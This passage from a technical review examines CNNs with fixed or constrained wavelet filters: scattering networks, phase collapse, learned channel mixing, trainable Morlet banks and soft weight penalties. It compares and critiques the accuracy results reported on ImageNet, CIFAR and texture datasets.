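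Soft-thresholding, a standard method for removing noise, works if the expansion represents the typical features of a class with a few large coefficients and spreads the accidental variation thinly over all the coefficients. Zarka and colleagues prove a version of this for classes made up of Gaussian clouds. In $d$ dimensions with noise level $\sigma$, thresholding reduces the noise variance from $\sigma^2d$ to the order of $\sigma^{2-1/s}\log d$, where $s>\tfrac12$ now describes how quickly the sorted coefficients of the cloud centres fall off. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified and photographs need not satisfy its assumptions, so we can't use it to predict how much thresholding will help in practice.

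They also tried a thresholded rectifier, $\max(u-\lambda,0)$, with a lower threshold. It sets all negative and small positive values to zero, so it can separate and concentrate at the same time.

### What the learned mixing contributes

Zarka and colleagues compared the complete network with versions that lack some of the learned steps. The table gives the error rates for both datasets and the number of learned weights for the ImageNet versions only. The ordinary network in the last row is ResNet-18 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

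| Network | ImageNet top-1 error | CIFAR-10 error | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets, predefined projections | 73.0% | 27.7% | 25.9M |
| Wavelets, learned projections | 42.3% | 12.8% | 27.6M |
| With soft-thresholding added | 31.4% | 8.0% | 31.2M |
| With thresholded rectifier added | 29.7% | 7.6% | 31.2M |
| ResNet | 30.2% | 8.8% | 11.7M |

Learning the projections cut the ImageNet error by 30.7 points, to about the level of AlexNet, and the thresholded rectifier cut it by another 12.6. None of the wavelet networks learned a spatial filter. Little of the improvement comes from having more weights, because the version with predefined projections already has 25.9 million in its classifier and a final projection. The most plausible explanation is that learned channel mixing recovers the accuracy that the fixed transform loses.

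However, the ablation changes the number of scales as well as the projections. The version with predefined projections uses four scales on ImageNet and three on CIFAR-10, while the learned versions use six and four. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra scales. They probably wouldn't have helped the predefined version much, since a fixed transform with six scales averages over 64 pixels and loses visible detail.

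Where the mixing takes place also matters. The local encoder of Oyallon and colleagues applied its 1×1 convolutions after a complete scattering transform, and had an ImageNet error of 43.0% despite its large fully connected layers. Zarka and colleagues instead mix channels at every scale, before the next block's wavelets and averaging discard more detail.

Measurements inside the CIFAR-10 network support the intended roles of the steps. On the training images, the first wavelets, ReLU and projection raised the Fisher ratio from 1.8 to 11. Every thresholding step then raised it further, from 11 to 13, 11 to 15, 15 to 22 and 25 to 40. The later wavelet steps changed it little and once lowered it, from 13 to 11, because a projection can discard useful information. The ratio is only a rough guide to accuracy. On ImageNet, both the ratio and the error were higher with soft-thresholding than with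 the thresholded rectifier (the ratios were 51 and 44).

Although its wavelets are fixed, the network has 31.2 million weights, 2.7 times as many as ResNet-18, mainly because the wavelets multiply the number of channels before each projection. In each of the last two blocks, the projection from 16,896 channels to 512 needs about 8.7 million weights. The difference in size is even greater on CIFAR-10, where the layer sizes imply about 11 million learned weights, compared with 0.27 million for ResNet-20. Larger ordinary networks, such as wide ResNets, make far fewer errors there.

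### Phase collapse

The thresholding steps leave it unclear which nonlinearity is essential. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, removed them and obtained a simpler network:

$$x_{j+1}=|WP_jx_j|$$

Here $P_j$ is a learned 1×1 convolution, $W$ applies the fixed wavelets and the bars stand for the modulus, which keeps the amplitude of each complex response and discards its phase. Guth and colleagues call this phase collapse.

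Their explanation starts from what happens when an image moves. If $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by $\tau$, and the wavelet $\psi$ has centre frequency $\xi$ and bandwidth $\sigma$, then

$$\|x_\tau\star\psi-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}(x\star\psi)\|_\infty\le\sigma\,|\tau|\,\|x\|_2$$

For a small shift the right-hand side is small, so the shift mainly changes the phase by $\xi\cdot\tau$. If objects of a class can appear anywhere within a neighbourhood, every phase is equally likely, and the average complex response is zero for every class. The average modulus can still differ between classes.

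Soft-thresholding instead reduces the amplitude and keeps the phase, so the average response stays at zero at any threshold. Guth and colleagues tested this by replacing the modulus with four functions that change only the amplitude. They also tried versions with skip connections, which pass the complex responses to the next layer alongside the nonlinearity's output. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10.

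| Nonlinearity | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus (discards phase) | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent of amplitude | 40.7% | 19.2% |
| Sigmoid of amplitude | 38.5% | 17.0% |
| Soft-sign of amplitude | 39.9% | 19.5% |

Without skip connections, all four phase-preserving networks did worse than the plain scattering transform, which has no learned mixing between its layers and an error of 27.7%. Learned mixing therefore also needs a nonlinearity that can make the result independent of exact position.

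Repeating the thresholding does not solve the problem. Guth and colleagues prove that the sparser a representation is, the more random its phases can be expected to be, and that when the phases are completely random, no further change of basis can make the representation much sparser. Their calculations suggest that the sum of the amplitudes, a standard measure of sparsity, can fall by at most about 11%. A second thresholding step can therefore remove little unless an earlier step discards the phase.

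On ImageNet, the modulus network had a top-1 error of 35.9%, and skip connections reduced it to 30.1%, close to ResNet-18's 30.2%. In a conference poster, Guth and colleagues call phase collapse "both sufficient and necessary" for this accuracy. The experiments support the somewhat weaker claim that discarding phase is essential somewhere in these networks. The version that discards it in every layer has an error 5.7 points higher than ResNet-18's. The version that matches ResNet-18 also gives each layer access to the phase, so the network can learn which phases to keep. Guth and colleagues explain that position becomes informative at larger scales, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and the sky is usually at the top.

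The skip connections increase the number of learned parameters on ImageNet from 36.0 million to 62.8 million, counting each complex weight as two. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network has 83.1 million, about 300 times as many as ResNet-20.

An ordinary network can also discard phase. For a real image, the modulus is exactly an average of rectified responses over all phases:

$$|x\star\psi|=\frac12\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\operatorname{ReLU}(x\star\psi_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

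where $\psi_\alpha$ is the real part of the wavelet after a phase shift of $\alpha$. Four phases give a usable approximation, which never falls below the true value and exceeds it by at most 41%. The learned projections of Zarka and colleagues receive exactly these four rectified versions. They can add them to remove the phase or subtract them to keep it.

Guth and colleagues tested whether the result depends on wavelets by changing the nonlinearity in a ResNet-18 with ordinary learned filters and no bias terms. The ImageNet error was 32.6% with a ReLU, 35.3% with an absolute value, and between 44.6% and 50.0% with three functions that preserve the sign, the equivalent of phase for real numbers. The same pattern therefore appears with learned filters, although the error was 2.7 points higher with the absolute value than with the ReLU.

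### Keeping phase for denoising

Phase matters more when a network has to produce an image. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (Marrakchi and Matei, 2026) uses fixed Morlet wavelets to remove noise from photographs, with learned layers that turn the wavelet features back into pixels. The score is peak signal-to-noise ratio, where each additional decibel (dB) means about 21% less squared error.

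Removing the subsampling from a standard scattering transform and reducing the averaging at fine scales raised the score from 24.19 to 26.36 dB. Giving the learned layers complex responses instead of amplitudes added another 1.03 dB. In a separate test, moving the phase values to random positions in the finished network lowered the score by 1.26 dB, while doing the same with the amplitudes lowered it by only 0.25 dB.

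These results are compatible with phase collapse in classification, because a classifier should usually give the same answer when an edge moves by a pixel, whereas a denoiser has to restore the edge to its original position. The skip connections used by Guth and colleagues suggest that classifiers benefit from some phase information too.

The final network, with its fixed wavelets, was still not a competitive denoiser. It scored 27.41 dB, 1.86 dB below DnCNN, a learned CNN. Marrakchi and Matei attribute the gap to the interpretable encoder. But BM3D, a hand-designed method from 2007, scores 28.57 dB, so fixed processing can't fully explain the gap. With a tenth of the training images, about 40 photographs, the gap to DnCNN widened to 2.81 dB, so this design did not share the advantage that scattering gave hybrid classifiers on small datasets. Marrakchi and Matei also trained the network to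 outline skin lesions, but they report only training-set scores, which can't show whether it works on new images.

### Learned mixing inside a scattering front end

In *A Learnable ScatterNet*, Cotter and Kingsbury (2019) had earlier built a layer that could replace any single convolution in a CNN. For each input channel, the layer computes the moduli of six oriented wavelet responses, along with a blurred copy of the channel. It then mixes these outputs across channels with a learned 1×1 convolution and applies a ReLU. The layer needs seven weights for each pair of input and output channels, compared with nine for a 3×3 convolution, although its wavelets cover at least 5×5 pixels. With 64 output channels, it needs 148 multiplications for each input value, compared with 576 for the 3×3 convolution.

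They put this layer in different places in a small CNN with six convolutional layers, or eight for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for some of the replacements.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| First | 91.3% | 69.5% | 57.7% |
| Third | 92.3% | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Second and fourth | 92.7% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Fourth and fifth | 89.1% | 67.3% | 57.5% |

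The layer did best when it alternated with ordinary convolutions near the start of the network. It did poorly as the first layer, where most designers put fixed filters. With only 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100, replacing the first layer lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 48.4%, even though a shortage of data ought to favour fixed filters. Most of the other differences are about one percentage point, and Cotter and Kingsbury don't report the variation between runs.

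They also tested learned mixing inside a hybrid network, which gives a more direct comparison than Zarka and colleagues' ablation because the number of scales stays the same. All four versions in the next table have a two-layer scattering front end and a convolutional head. The weight counts are for the CIFAR networks.

| Front end | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
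| Fixed scattering | 89.4% | 67.0% | 58.1% | 2.6M |
| Scattering with learned mixing | 91.1% | 70.7% | 59.6% | 2.7M |
| Learned convolution, then fixed scattering | 91.6% | 70.8% | 60.8% | 3.7M |
| Learned convolution, then scattering with mixing | 93.0% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 4.3M |

Learned mixing added 1.5 to 3.7 points and about 0.1 million weights. A small learned convolution in front of the wavelets helped slightly more, and the two gains were largely additive. However, putting a learned layer first undermines the purpose of a specified front end, because the known filters no longer act on the pixels. The best version still scored well below a large wide ResNet with 36.5 million weights, which reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on CIFAR-100.

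### Fixed kernels in standard architectures

Wavelet networks need their own architecture, whereas *ExplainFix* (Gaudio, Faloutsos and colleagues, 2023) keeps standard CNNs and freezes every spatial kernel at its starting value. Training can still change the 1×1 convolutions, which the paper does not count as spatial.

One method builds kernels from small patterns based on $a=(1,1,1)$ and $b=(1,0,-1)$. Multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another gives a 3×3 kernel. Combining $a$ with $b$ produces edge detectors, and combining $b$ with itself produces a diagonal pattern. Other frequencies give finer patterns, and each frozen kernel is a random mixture of three such patterns. A second method analyses the kernels of a trained network and draws new ones with similar statistics. A third freezes the kernels of a network trained on ImageNet. The last two methods also fix the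 kernels during training, but they derive them from learned networks, so nobody designed those patterns or can describe them with a formula.

Gaudio and colleagues tested four architectures on two medical image datasets and report equal or better accuracy with up to 100 times fewer spatial kernels after pruning. Pruning also made training up to 17% faster. The result suggests that many kernels in these networks are unnecessary, at least for medical images. It does not show this for large collections of everyday photographs, where classifiers have to distinguish many more kinds of object.

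A classifier can work with even fewer fixed spatial filters. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, drew all spatial kernels from a pool of 16 and learned 1×1 combinations of their outputs. They tested this on datasets including CIFAR-10 and smaller collections of flowers, birds, aircraft and cars.

### Whether the filters need to be meaningful

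Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, found that many CNN architectures reach high accuracy with fixed random spatial kernels, as long as learned 1×1 convolutions can combine them. This suggests that fixed wavelets may not work because they detect meaningful patterns. Learning the spatial kernels improved accuracy only slightly at 3×3, but more as the kernels grew.

Simple algebra explains much of this. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, and nine random kernels are almost certain to be linearly independent, so any 3×3 kernel is a weighted sum of them. If there is no nonlinearity in between, channel mixing can therefore learn any filter that ordinary training could have learned, even though the kernels themselves are fixed. For 7×7 kernels, this would take 49 random kernels.

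Learned mixing can also combine wavelets into filters outside the fixed bank, though a few wavelets can't produce every possible pattern. In the network of Zarka and colleagues, a projection can subtract the rectified responses of two opposite wavelets to recover the unrectified response, and combine it with others. The skip connections of Guth and colleagues provide the unrectified responses directly. In both networks, what each channel detects therefore depends on the learned weights.

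Some comparisons favour wavelets over random filters. On ImageNet, the linear classifier that Oyallon and colleagues trained on scattering features beat a CNN with random filters, but that CNN could not learn to combine its filters between layers. Guth and colleagues remark that attempts to explain CNNs as random-filter systems never led to accuracy close to a ResNet's, but those explanations did not include learned mixing at every layer. Gaudio and colleagues conclude that frozen kernels should be "steered", meaning built as weighted combinations of basic patterns. However, they count untrained random kernels as steered, so their conclusion is not an argument against random filters.

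Zarka and colleagues and Guth and colleagues show that wavelets are sufficient for ResNet-level accuracy when training can mix the channels, but not that they are necessary. Replacing the wavelets in one of these networks with random kernels of the same size, and leaving everything else unchanged, would settle the question, but neither group reports this experiment. The better-supported reasons for choosing wavelets over random kernels are that each wavelet has a known scale and orientation, that subsampling wavelet moduli loses little information, and that mathematicians can prove how wavelets respond to shifts and deformations.

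### The distance from leading classifiers

ResNet-18 is a low standard for a current classifier. The best fixed-filter network from Zarka and colleagues reaches 70.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while the 2022 record was 91.0%. The best models of 2025 and 2026 are therefore at least 20.7 points ahead, and the fixed-filter network makes more than three times as many errors as they do.

The record-holding networks are far larger and learn from far more images, so this gap does not isolate the effect of fixing the filters. A fair test would train a large modern architecture twice on the same data, once with learned spatial filters and once with fixed ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a network with fixed filters in every layer. The ImageNet evidence extends only to the smallest standard ResNet, which the wavelet networks needed about three to five times as many learned weights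 to match.

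## Filter banks whose parameters are trained within limits

The designer of a fixed filter bank chooses its wavelengths and orientations before seeing the task, and choices that suit chest X-rays may not suit textures. Training can fit the bank to the images, but it can also change the filters until the designer's description no longer applies to them, which defeats the purpose of specifying them.

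A hard constraint defines every filter by a formula, so that training adjusts only the formula's parameters. Trainable Gabor layers work this way. *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) introduced an audio precedent, in which training sets only the low and high cutoff frequencies of each band-pass filter. A soft constraint lets training change every weight separately, but adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the original wavelets.

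### Morlet wavelets with trainable settings

Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *Parametric Scattering Networks*, put a hard constraint on the scattering transform. Every filter remains a Morlet wavelet:

$$\psi(u)=e^{-(u'^2+\gamma^2v^2)/(2\sigma^2)}\left(e^{i\xi u'}-\beta\right)$$

Here $u'$ and $v$ are the distances across and along the stripes. Training adjusts the window width $\sigma$, the frequency $\xi$, the aspect ratio $\gamma$ and the orientation $\theta$. These settings determine $\beta$, the correction for uniform grey.

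In Gauthier and colleagues' canonical version, each wavelet has its own four parameters, so a bank with two scales and eight orientations has 16 wavelets and 64 trainable parameters. In their equivariant version, all the wavelets at one scale share a width, frequency and aspect ratio, and their orientations stay evenly spaced. Training can only reshape each scale's set or rotate it as a whole, which leaves eight trainable parameters. For comparison, they trained a pixel-wise version that starts from the same wavelets but lets every weight change freely.

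Gradients reach the parameters through the chain rule, as in a trainable Gabor layer. Without the correction $\beta$, the wavelet changes with three of its parameters as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial\xi}=iu'\,\psi,\qquad\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{u'^2+\gamma^2v^2}{\sigma^3}\,\psi,\qquad\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial\gamma}=-\frac{\gamma v^2}{\sigma^2}\,\psi$$

The gradient must also pass through the modulus, whose derivative at a response $z$ is $z/|z|$. For example, if the response is $3+4i$, raising its real part by 0.1 raises the modulus from 5 to about 5.06. An order-2 coefficient is computed with a fine wavelet and then a coarser one, so its gradient reaches the fine wavelet through the coarser one. With two scales and eight orientations, each fine wavelet contributes to one order-1 map and eight order-2 maps per colour, and its update sums the gradients from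 all of them.

With a linear classifier and 224×224 images, calculating these gradients slowed training from 78 to 24 images per second and raised memory use from 1.3 to 13.7 GB.

Gauthier and colleagues compared two initializations. The first is the standard scattering bank, which they describe as a tight frame, meaning its combined squared response is the same at every frequency. Morlet wavelets only approximate this property. The second draws every parameter at random, with window widths from 1 to 5 pixels and wavelengths from 6.3 to 12.6 pixels.

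### Results by training-set size

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over ten runs. Trained banks use the canonical version unless the table says otherwise.

| Front end | Head | 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bank, fixed | Linear | 36.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| Standard bank, trained | Linear | 37.8 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 69.6 |
| Standard bank, trained (equivariant) | Linear | 39.7 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 66.7 |
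| Standard bank, trained pixel-wise | Linear | 32.3 | 47.1 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| Random bank, fixed | Linear | 29.8 | 41.9 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Random bank, trained | Linear | 34.8 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 69.4 |
| Standard bank, fixed | Wide ResNet | 43.2 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 92.3 |
| Standard bank, trained | Wide ResNet | 43.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| Standard bank, trained pixel-wise | Wide ResNet | 39.2 | 54.1 | 57.6 | 93.0 |
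| None | Wide ResNet | 38.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 96.8 |

Training 64 parameters added about four points with a linear classifier at every size except the smallest. It added at most two points with a wide ResNet as the head, presumably because the ResNet can compensate for a poorly fitted filter bank.

The hard constraint improved accuracy as well as readability. The pixel-wise version was less accurate than the canonical one in every comparison, including by 12.5 points with 1,000 images and a wide ResNet. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to too many free weights for too little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel-wise version with a linear classifier was still less accurate than the untrained bank when trained on all 50,000 images.

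These results also weaken the earlier case for hybrids on small datasets. With 500 images, Oyallon and colleagues found that a fixed hybrid beat a wide ResNet by 8.2 points, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found it 1.3 points behind. The likely reason is AutoAugment, a preset collection of image alterations that Gauthier and colleagues applied to the training images. Without it, the accuracy of their trained hybrid dropped from 63.1% to 54.2%, close to the 54.7% that Oyallon and colleagues reported. This explanation remains untested because Gauthier and colleagues did not run the wide ResNet without AutoAugment.

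Scattering kept a clearer advantage on two specialised datasets, COVIDx CRX-2 (chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19) and KTH-TIPS2 (photographs of 11 materials).

| Network | X-rays, 100 images | X-rays, 500 | X-rays, 1,000 | Materials, 1,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank + linear | 81.1% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Trained bank + linear | 82.3% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 66.1% |
| Fixed bank + wide ResNet | 80.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 68.8% |
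| Trained bank + wide ResNet | 81.2% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 69.2% |
| Wide ResNet alone | 80.5% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 51.2% |

On the materials, scattering added about 18 points, and training the bank made no measurable difference. On the X-rays, training the bank with 1,000 images improved the wide ResNet head by 1.8 points, but that is only about seven of the 400 test images. None of the networks had pretrained weights, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

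### What training changes in the bank

Each trained filter still has a wavelength, a width and an orientation, so an inspector can describe how training changed it. Gauthier and colleagues paired each trained wavelet with the most similar one in the standard bank and added up the differences. The wavelets became more selective for orientation on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays but less selective on the materials, where they also moved furthest from the standard bank. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that recognising objects depends on edges, while textures need less precise information about direction. The large changes on the materials did not improve accuracy, however, so the distance a filter moves is a poor measure of how much the task required the change.

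The trained settings also depend on their initial values. Randomly initialized banks moved towards the standard one but ended much further from it than banks that had started there. When trained on all of CIFAR-10, networks with the two kinds of bank still reached almost the same accuracy (69.4% and 69.6%). The settings therefore show exactly which wavelets a network uses, but not that the task needs those particular ones. However, when Gauthier and colleagues disturbed a parameter of a trained network and resumed training, the parameter soon returned to nearly its previous value.

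Labels may contribute little to these settings. Gauthier and colleagues also trained the wavelet parameters with SimCLR, which rewards similar features for two altered copies of the same unlabelled image. A linear classifier on this bank reached 52.9% accuracy with 500 labelled images, compared with 52.7% for a bank trained on the labels. The SimCLR bank had learned from many more images, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of labels. The result is consistent with Chowers and Weiss's finding that first layers adapt largely to the statistics of the images.

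The transform can lose some of its guarantees when its filters are trained. Mallat's proof that it is non-expansive requires a limit on the filters' combined response, which the Morlet formula alone does not enforce. This limit is easy to check on a trained bank because the filters are known. Instead of giving a proof, Gauthier and colleagues tested how the coefficients respond to distortion. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 10°, shifted them by up to 22 pixels, and sheared, enlarged and warped them. The coefficients of trained and fixed banks changed by similar proportions.

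### More filters per scale

Larger filter banks improve accuracy when they are trained. With a linear classifier, all of CIFAR-10 and no AutoAugment, a trained bank reached 63.6% accuracy with two filters per scale, 70.9% with four, 74.9% with eight and 77.3% with sixteen. The gains stopped at about fourteen filters per scale. A fixed bank did not improve between eight filters per scale (70.7%) and sixteen (70.6%). With 500 images, doubling the number of filters raised the trained bank's accuracy from 50.7% to 54.2% but lowered the fixed bank's from 49.7% to 48.2%.

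In a fixed bank, extra filters only divide the 180° range of orientations more finely, whereas training can give each one a different wavelength and shape. The gain cannot come from the larger classifier, because the fixed bank had one too. The drawback is a larger output, which grows from 243 to 867 channels for a colour image when a two-scale bank goes from eight to sixteen filters per scale.

### An application to radar images

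*Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four trainable parameters to identify vehicles and aircraft in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from reflected radio pulses, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots where its surfaces scatter the pulses back. This physical scattering is unrelated to the scattering transform. Zhao and colleagues choose Morlet wavelets because they observe that the spots are roughly circular or elliptical and resemble a Gaussian window. They also leave out the subsampling to keep fine detail.

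The trained wavelets feed two learned modules based on vision transformers. One divides the target into parts without part labels, and the other weighs the parts to classify the target. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the components on nine vehicle types, training on images from one viewing angle and testing on another.

| Front end | No part modules | Finding parts | Finding and weighing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
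| Ordinary CNN | 59.2% | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Trained wavelets | 63.6% | 74.8% | 77.8% |

The wavelets added 4.4 points on their own and about two when the part modules were present. The modules, which are learned, added far more, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the less transparent part of the network. On six types of aircraft, the complete system reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the best of eight other networks.

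Zhao and colleagues did not test a fixed wavelet bank, so the experiment can't show whether training the parameters helped. They also don't report the final parameter values, which would show how the bank had adapted to radar. They base their claim of interpretability on pictures of the feature maps and on each part's contribution to the classification. In the aircraft test, the same part contributed most to every class, and they conclude that it represents something common to all aircraft. Such a contribution doesn't explain why the network assigned an aircraft to one type rather than another.

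### Starting from an exact algorithm

Zhang and colleagues use a soft constraint to preserve what they call specific algorithmic interpretability, which connects a network's trained weights to definite operations, such as measuring vertical stripes of a certain width. They call the loss of this connection in ordinary training the algorithmic alignment gap. Generic algorithmic interpretability depends only on the architecture. For example, a network whose layers follow the steps of sparse coding, which represents each input with a few patterns from a dictionary, still performs sparse coding after training, but this does not explain what the learned dictionary contains.

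A trained Morlet bank automatically has a specific interpretation. Zhang and colleagues wanted a much more flexible network, so they started from free weights that compute a known algorithm. They did not test the method of Gauthier and colleagues, so there is no direct comparison of the two constraints.

Their algorithm estimates the statistics of a texture. They treat each image as a sample from a random process whose statistics are the same everywhere, and assume that averages over one large image approximate the averages of the whole process. Each scattering coefficient can then be interpreted as an estimate of how strongly a certain pattern appears in that kind of texture. As an informal check, they adjusted images of random noise until the scattering coefficients matched those of real textures. The resulting images looked similar to the originals.

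The network computes the scattering transform with ordinary 5×5 convolutions. Each block filters its input with a blur and four oriented wavelets, then keeps every second position, so the same small kernels cover larger areas in later blocks. Unlike in a standard scattering transform, the output for channel $c$ and wavelet $k$ can also draw on a set $\mathcal N(c)$ of nearby channels:

$$z_{c,k}(u)=\sum_{c'\in\mathcal N(c)}\big(x_{c'}\star K_{(c,k),c'}\big)(2u)$$

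At the start, the kernel for the channel itself is the wavelet and the kernels for all the other channels are zero, so the network computes the scattering transform exactly.

Training first fits a linear classifier with the filters frozen. It then adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\sum_nL\big(h_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\,\|\theta_\psi-\theta_{\psi,0}\|_2$$

where $L$ is the error on image $x_n$ with label $y_n$, $h_\theta$ is the network, $\theta_\psi$ stands for the filter weights and $\theta_{\psi,0}$ for their starting values. Zhang and colleagues tried $\lambda=0$, 0.1 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, and the wavelets are only a starting point, like the Gabor initializations of Rivas and Rai.

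The paper's training details give this formula with the distance unsquared, but the main text squares it. A squared penalty barely resists small movements of the weights, while an unsquared one pulls them back equally strongly at any distance.

### What the bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason for keeping the weights close to their starting values. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network within a distance $R$ of the start satisfies

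$$R_0\le\widehat R_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{R^2h\ln(4dh)/\tau^2+\ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}}$$

The left side is the error rate on new images. The first term on the right is the share of the $M$ training images that the network classifies wrongly, or correctly by a margin of at most $\gamma$. The network has $d$ weight matrices, whose largest dimension is $h$, and $\tau$ is how much the weights can change without any output changing by $\gamma/4$ or more. A network that stays close to weights chosen without the data is less able to memorise its training images. All else being equal, the allowance for error on new images grows roughly in proportion to $R$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images.

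As Zhang and colleagues say, the bound motivates the design but does not certify the accuracy of a trained network. With illustrative values of $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $h=100$, $d=10$ and 3,000 images, the second term is about 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The dependence on $R$ is also worse than it looks, because the tolerance $\tau$ proved for scattering networks shrinks as $R$ grows. The stability proof treats each scattering path as a separate chain of filters, so it does not directly cover the connections between channels that were added for the experiments.

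### Results on four datasets

The datasets are DTD (everyday textures in 47 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (photographs of materials in real scenes) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). The comparison includes the same network with random starting weights and Zarka and colleagues' design, which keeps its wavelets fixed and learns the channel mixing. The table gives average accuracy in percent for different shares of the training data.

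| Dataset and share | Fixed scattering | Random start, no penalty | Wavelet start, λ=0 | Wavelet start, λ=1 | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, 100% | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, 100% | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
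| MinC-2500, 5% | 29.7 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 44.2 |
| MinC-2500, 100% | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, 100% | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

Initializing the filters as wavelets rather than randomly helped most when data was scarce. On EuroSAT, wavelet initialization led by 19 points with eight or nine images per class and by 2.5 points with all the data. On SuroTex, the lead disappeared.

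For networks that already start as wavelets, the penalty makes the network more readable but usually less accurate. The network without it was the most accurate of the three wavelet-start versions in most tests, and with all the data a penalty of $\lambda=1$ lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues report that anchoring a network to the scattering weights improved accuracy in a separate test on randomly initialized networks.

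It usually reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, as the bound suggests. On the full MinC-2500 dataset, the gap fell from 20.2 points to 3.0, but training accuracy fell from 77% to 53% and test accuracy fell too, so the smaller gap did not make the network more useful. On EuroSAT, the gap grew slightly.

Zarka and colleagues' network was clearly better on MinC-2500 with 5% or more of the data, and led by 12.4 points with all of it. It was also slightly ahead on SuroTex with 5% or more. Zhang and colleagues note that MinC-2500 is the least texture-like of the four datasets, so their statistical model fits it worst. Zarka and colleagues' network has many more weights, with 9.5 million compared with 2.6 million on MinC-2500 and 37.2 million compared with 0.1 million on SuroTex. But its spatial filters are still exact wavelets, so on MinC-2500 the more accurate network is also the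 one whose filters an inspector knows better. On DTD it did worse than even the fixed scattering transform.

### How wavelet-like the trained filters remain

Zhang and colleagues checked the trained filters in three ways. The simplest check measures a filter's response to uniform grey, which is zero for a wavelet. In networks initialized with wavelets, the typical filter had a small response after training, and a stronger penalty made it smaller. In randomly initialized networks, large responses were normal. The worst filter in each wavelet-initialized network got worse with more training data, although the penalty limited this. The test can show that a filter is not a wavelet but can't confirm that it is one, because many other kernels also have weights that sum to zero.

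A stricter measure finds the Morlet wavelet $m$ that best fits a trained filter $g$ and calculates the relative error:

$$\rho=\frac{\|g-m\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

A value of 0.1, for example, would mean that the wavelet accounts for all but about 1% of the filter's energy. Filters that had moved less were closer to Morlet wavelets on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues also found that filters initialized as wavelets were closer to Morlet wavelets than randomly initialized filters that had moved equally far. They infer that training keeps the filters within the Morlet family. This comparison is weak evidence, because the random filters started far from that family. Moving wavelets the same distance in random directions would be a better control.

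The remaining measure compares the orientation, frequency and width of each fitted wavelet with those of its counterpart in the original bank. These hardly changed with $\lambda=1$, but changed substantially without the penalty on every dataset except EuroSAT. Such changes matter because a scattering transform needs wavelets spread over different scales and orientations, and a network could lose that spread even if every filter remained a perfect wavelet.

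The penalty measures only how far the weights move, so it does not directly target any of these properties. Some large movements leave the filter's description valid. Rotating the Gabor filter in the earlier worked example by 90 degrees would move its weights by about 1.4 times their norm, but the result would still be a Gabor filter. Adding the same small amount to all 25 weights of a 5×5 kernel moves them much less but makes the kernel respond to uniform grey. A hard constraint allows the rotation and rules out the added constant.

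The measures also describe filters one at a time, so they do not show how the network combines channels. Each filter takes input from three channels on DTD, MinC-2500 and SuroTex, and from as many as 27 on EuroSAT. Most of the kernels therefore start at zero and have no original wavelet for comparison. If a channel originally responds to vertical stripes and training adds a strong connection from a channel for horizontal ones, both kernels could pass every test even though the output has become a mixture of the two patterns. Comparing the sizes of the new and original kernels would show how far each channel has become a mixture, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this.

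## Whether a specified front end makes a network more robust

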